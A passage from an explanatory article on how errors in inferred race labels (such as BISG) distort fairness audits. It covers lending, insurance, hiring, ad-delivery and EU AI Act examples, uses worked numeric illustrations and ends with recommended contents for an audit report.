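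The American Financial Services Association, which represents lenders, commissioned a study in which Baines and Courchane tested BISG on mortgage data with recorded race. According to the car dealers' association NADA, they found that the bureau's method overestimated the number of African Americans by 41%, and the bureau disagreed publicly but gave no reasons. *Assessing Disparate Impact for Machine Learning Credit Scoring Models* (2021) reports that Baines and Courchane could not replicate the bureau's measure from its published code. In the bureau's own earlier test, adding up the probabilities overestimated the number of Hispanic applicants by only 4%, according to Rata Associates' *BISG Proxy Methodology* (2026).

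Overcounting a group does not by itself overstate the total harm to it. Suppose 1,000 Black borrowers each paid $100 too much, and a proxy labels all of them Black along with 410 White borrowers who paid the normal price. If the errors are unrelated to price, the measured difference is $100 × 1,000/1,410, or about $71. Multiplying that by 1,410 people gives $100,000, the correct total. But if that money were split equally among everyone labeled Black, 29% of it would go to White borrowers who were not overcharged.

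The total would be too high if the White borrowers labelled Black also paid more than other White borrowers. There is some evidence of such errors. Xin and colleagues cite two mortgage studies for overstated gaps, one by Baines and Courchane and one by Zhang from 2018, so the criticism does not rest on the industry's study alone. But car buyers and their loans differ from mortgage applicants and their loans. Without data on the race of Ally's borrowers, nobody could show whether the 0.29 points were too high, or by how much.

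Part of the dispute was about statistical controls rather than labels. The lenders' association told the trade magazine F&I and Showroom that its gaps were much smaller partly because its study adjusted for factors such as loan length, down payment and competing offers. The law firm Orrick (2014) noted that the bureau's paper did not explain which controls it used or how large a gap it treated as a violation. If both sides had published the gap before and after each adjustment, readers could have seen how much of the disagreement came from BISG.

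### Insurance in Colorado and New York

A 2021 Colorado law forbids insurers to use outside consumer data, or models built on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate. In September 2023 the state's insurance regulator proposed requiring life insurers to run an annual test, which Xin and colleagues still describe as a draft in 2026. Each insurer would infer applicants' race from first name, surname and address, then regress approvals and premiums on inferred race, controlling for policy type and size, age, gender and tobacco use. If a gap was statistically significant and exceeded a set size, the insurer would have to find out which data contributed to it.

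The procedure, as Xin and colleagues summarize it, has no step for checking or correcting the inferred labels. If labelling errors shrink a real gap below the threshold, the insurer never reaches the second stage. The industry's counterproposal of June 2024 would allow other approved proxies and more choice of controls. It would also test only for gaps that remain among people with the same model output, so it could miss discrimination built into the model.

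New York gives insurers more discretion. In Insurance Circular Letter No. 7, from July 2024, the state encourages insurers to assess whether their underwriting and pricing disproportionately harm protected groups. It does not expect them to collect more data on those groups and lets them infer membership by "accepted statistical methodologies", but it does not specify those methods or require insurers to correct for their errors. Both states' tests compare approvals and prices, whereas an equalized-odds audit would also need data on which applicants turned out to be good risks.

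### Hiring audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. The auditor reports each group's impact ratio, which is its selection rate divided by the highest group's. Applied to the lender, the formula gives a true ratio of 33.3%/50%, or 0.67, but the recorded labels give 0.74, so random labelling errors make the disparity look smaller on this measure too.

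The city's consumer department, which enforces the law, has told employers not to use imputed or inferred group data in these audits. This rules out BISG, so the audit covers only people who state their group, and they may differ from those who don't. As *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* describes, the published audit must give the source of the data and the number of people whose group is unknown. A reader can use that number to calculate how far the ratio might move if the missing people all belonged to one group. The implementing rules also let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, although labelling errors usually distort the results of small groups most.

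### The EU AI Act and outside data holders

European data-protection law restricts data on race and ethnic origin more tightly than most personal data, but it does not give data on sex this extra protection. As an exception, Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act lets providers of high-risk AI systems process data on race and ethnic origin when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and when other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this exception to other AI systems and to organizations that use them.

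The Act also requires training, validation and testing data for high-risk systems to be as free of errors as possible, but it gives no method for measuring errors in group labels. Providers must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. Auditing the repaired system requires sorting the validation sample by the new decisions, so providers should do this audit before they delete the sample.

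Another option is to have a trusted third party hold the demographic data. Xin and colleagues cite a 2023 UK government report that discusses such third parties, which could link or evaluate the data without passing individual answers to the company. A third party could also supply the error rates that a correction needs.

### LinkedIn's race estimates

LinkedIn's system combines BISG with the answers of members who reported their race in a survey. The part of the company that runs the test and the part that supplies data on the AI system exchange only encrypted records. Neither learns an individual's race probabilities together with that person's test data. The system adds privacy noise to hide who took part in the survey, and LinkedIn keeps only totals after a test.

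Badrinarayanan and colleagues first considered using the survey, weighted to correct for who had answered, but judged that the results would not be reliable enough to guide decisions.

LinkedIn sometimes measures predictive rate parity, which holds when people with the same prediction have the same outcomes in every group. Equalized odds instead compares predictions among people with the same outcome, so a classifier can satisfy either criterion and fail the other. For the lender, predictive parity would compare the share of accepted applicants who would repay, which is 91% in the majority and 60% in the minority. With the recorded group labels, the shares are 89% and 66%.

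Encryption protects members' privacy but does not remove the bias that can come from weighting by BISG probabilities. LinkedIn could check the probabilities against the survey answers, separately for each prediction and outcome, and publish only the totals. But members who volunteered for the survey may differ from those who didn't.

### A skew hidden by inferred race

*Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) studies audits of the algorithms that decide which social-media users see an ad. The auditor runs two ads at the same time for the same audience, for instance one for a job held mostly by men and one for a job held mostly by women. If the platform shows the first ad to relatively more men, its algorithm is the likely cause, because other influences, such as the higher price of reaching women, affect both ads.

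The auditor estimates how much the share of recipients from a group differs between the two ads. This is not equalized odds, because the auditor has no outcome Y indicating who should have seen each ad.

When an auditor infers race, labelling errors also shrink the measured difference in racial makeup between two ads' audiences. Suppose Black users make up 55% of one ad's recipients and 50% of another's. If the proxy misses 30% of Black users and labels 5% of the others Black, the measured shares are 40.8% and 37.5%. With 1,000 recipients per ad, the true difference of 5 points would be statistically significant, but the measured difference of 3.3 points is not.

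The platform reports only totals for the people it reached, so the auditor cannot correct each recipient's label. Imana and colleagues instead modeled how the error rates in the targeted audience carry over to the recipients. They estimated error rates on a real population and then simulated ads with known amounts of skew. The corrected audit detected skew that the uncorrected audit could miss when the sample or the skew was small.

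In the example above, however, correction alone could not make the result significant, because it increases the chance error along with the difference. Auditors who detect more skew after correction should therefore show that their test allows for the larger chance error. A test that doesn't may also detect skew where none exists.

Platforms also use inferred race in their own systems. In a 2022 settlement with the Justice Department, Meta agreed to reduce bias in how it delivers housing, job and credit ads. Its system uses BISG to estimate the racial make-up of an ad's audience. Imana and colleagues note that Meta's paper acknowledges BISG's errors but does not explicitly account for them.

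### What an audit report should contain

*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* proposes nine entries for audits that compare several models and recommend one. Three describe the models and the rule for choosing between them. Three more give a baseline for ordinary variation, the number of people without a group label, and whether some groups lack labels more often than others. The other three cover combinations of attributes such as race and sex, the worst-served group, and the accuracy for that group.

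The baseline can change how a reader interprets a result. In the paper's tests on US census data, hiding group labels changed the recommended model in 37.3% of comparisons. That sounds alarming, but simply rerunning the audit with every label present changed the recommendation in 53.8%. (The reruns also drew different people, so this is not a pure measure of randomness in the algorithms.)

The proposal is about missing labels, and its tests measure every gap using the true groups. An audit with wrong labels needs further entries. The next table shows the main ones for the lender, assuming the auditor learned the true groups of 500 random applicants who would repay and 1,000 who would not, all outside the audit data. Gaps are in percentage points, with 95% intervals in parentheses.

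| | Would repay | Would not repay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minority recorded as majority, accepted | 18 of 60 | 24 of 80 |
| Minority recorded as majority, rejected | 12 of 40 | 96 of 320 |
| Majority recorded as minority, accepted | 16 of 320 | 3 of 60 |
| Majority recorded as minority, rejected | 4 of 80 | 27 of 540 |
| Measured gap | 14.1 (10.7 to 17.5) | 7.3 (5.1 to 9.5) |
| Corrected gap | 20.0 (14.5 to 25.5) | 10.0 (6.9 to 13.1) |

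The report should also state where the recorded labels came from, whose classification counts as true, how the auditor chose the validation sample, and how many people in it responded. It should give the number of people accepted and rejected for each combination of recorded label and outcome, so that readers who doubt the error rates can redo the correction with their own estimates.

Finally, the report has to state the assumption behind the correction and show how much the corrected gap depends on it. Here the auditor used a global matrix, which assumes conditional independence. The sample is consistent with this assumption, but it cannot rule out a difference of about 5 points in label error rates between accepted and rejected majority applicants who would repay. A difference of that size would move the corrected gap in true positive rates by about 6 points in either direction, and the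 intervals in the table do not include this uncertainty. If the lender has already used the same labels to repair its classifier, the assumption is probably false, so the report should disclose the repair and include the gaps measured before it.
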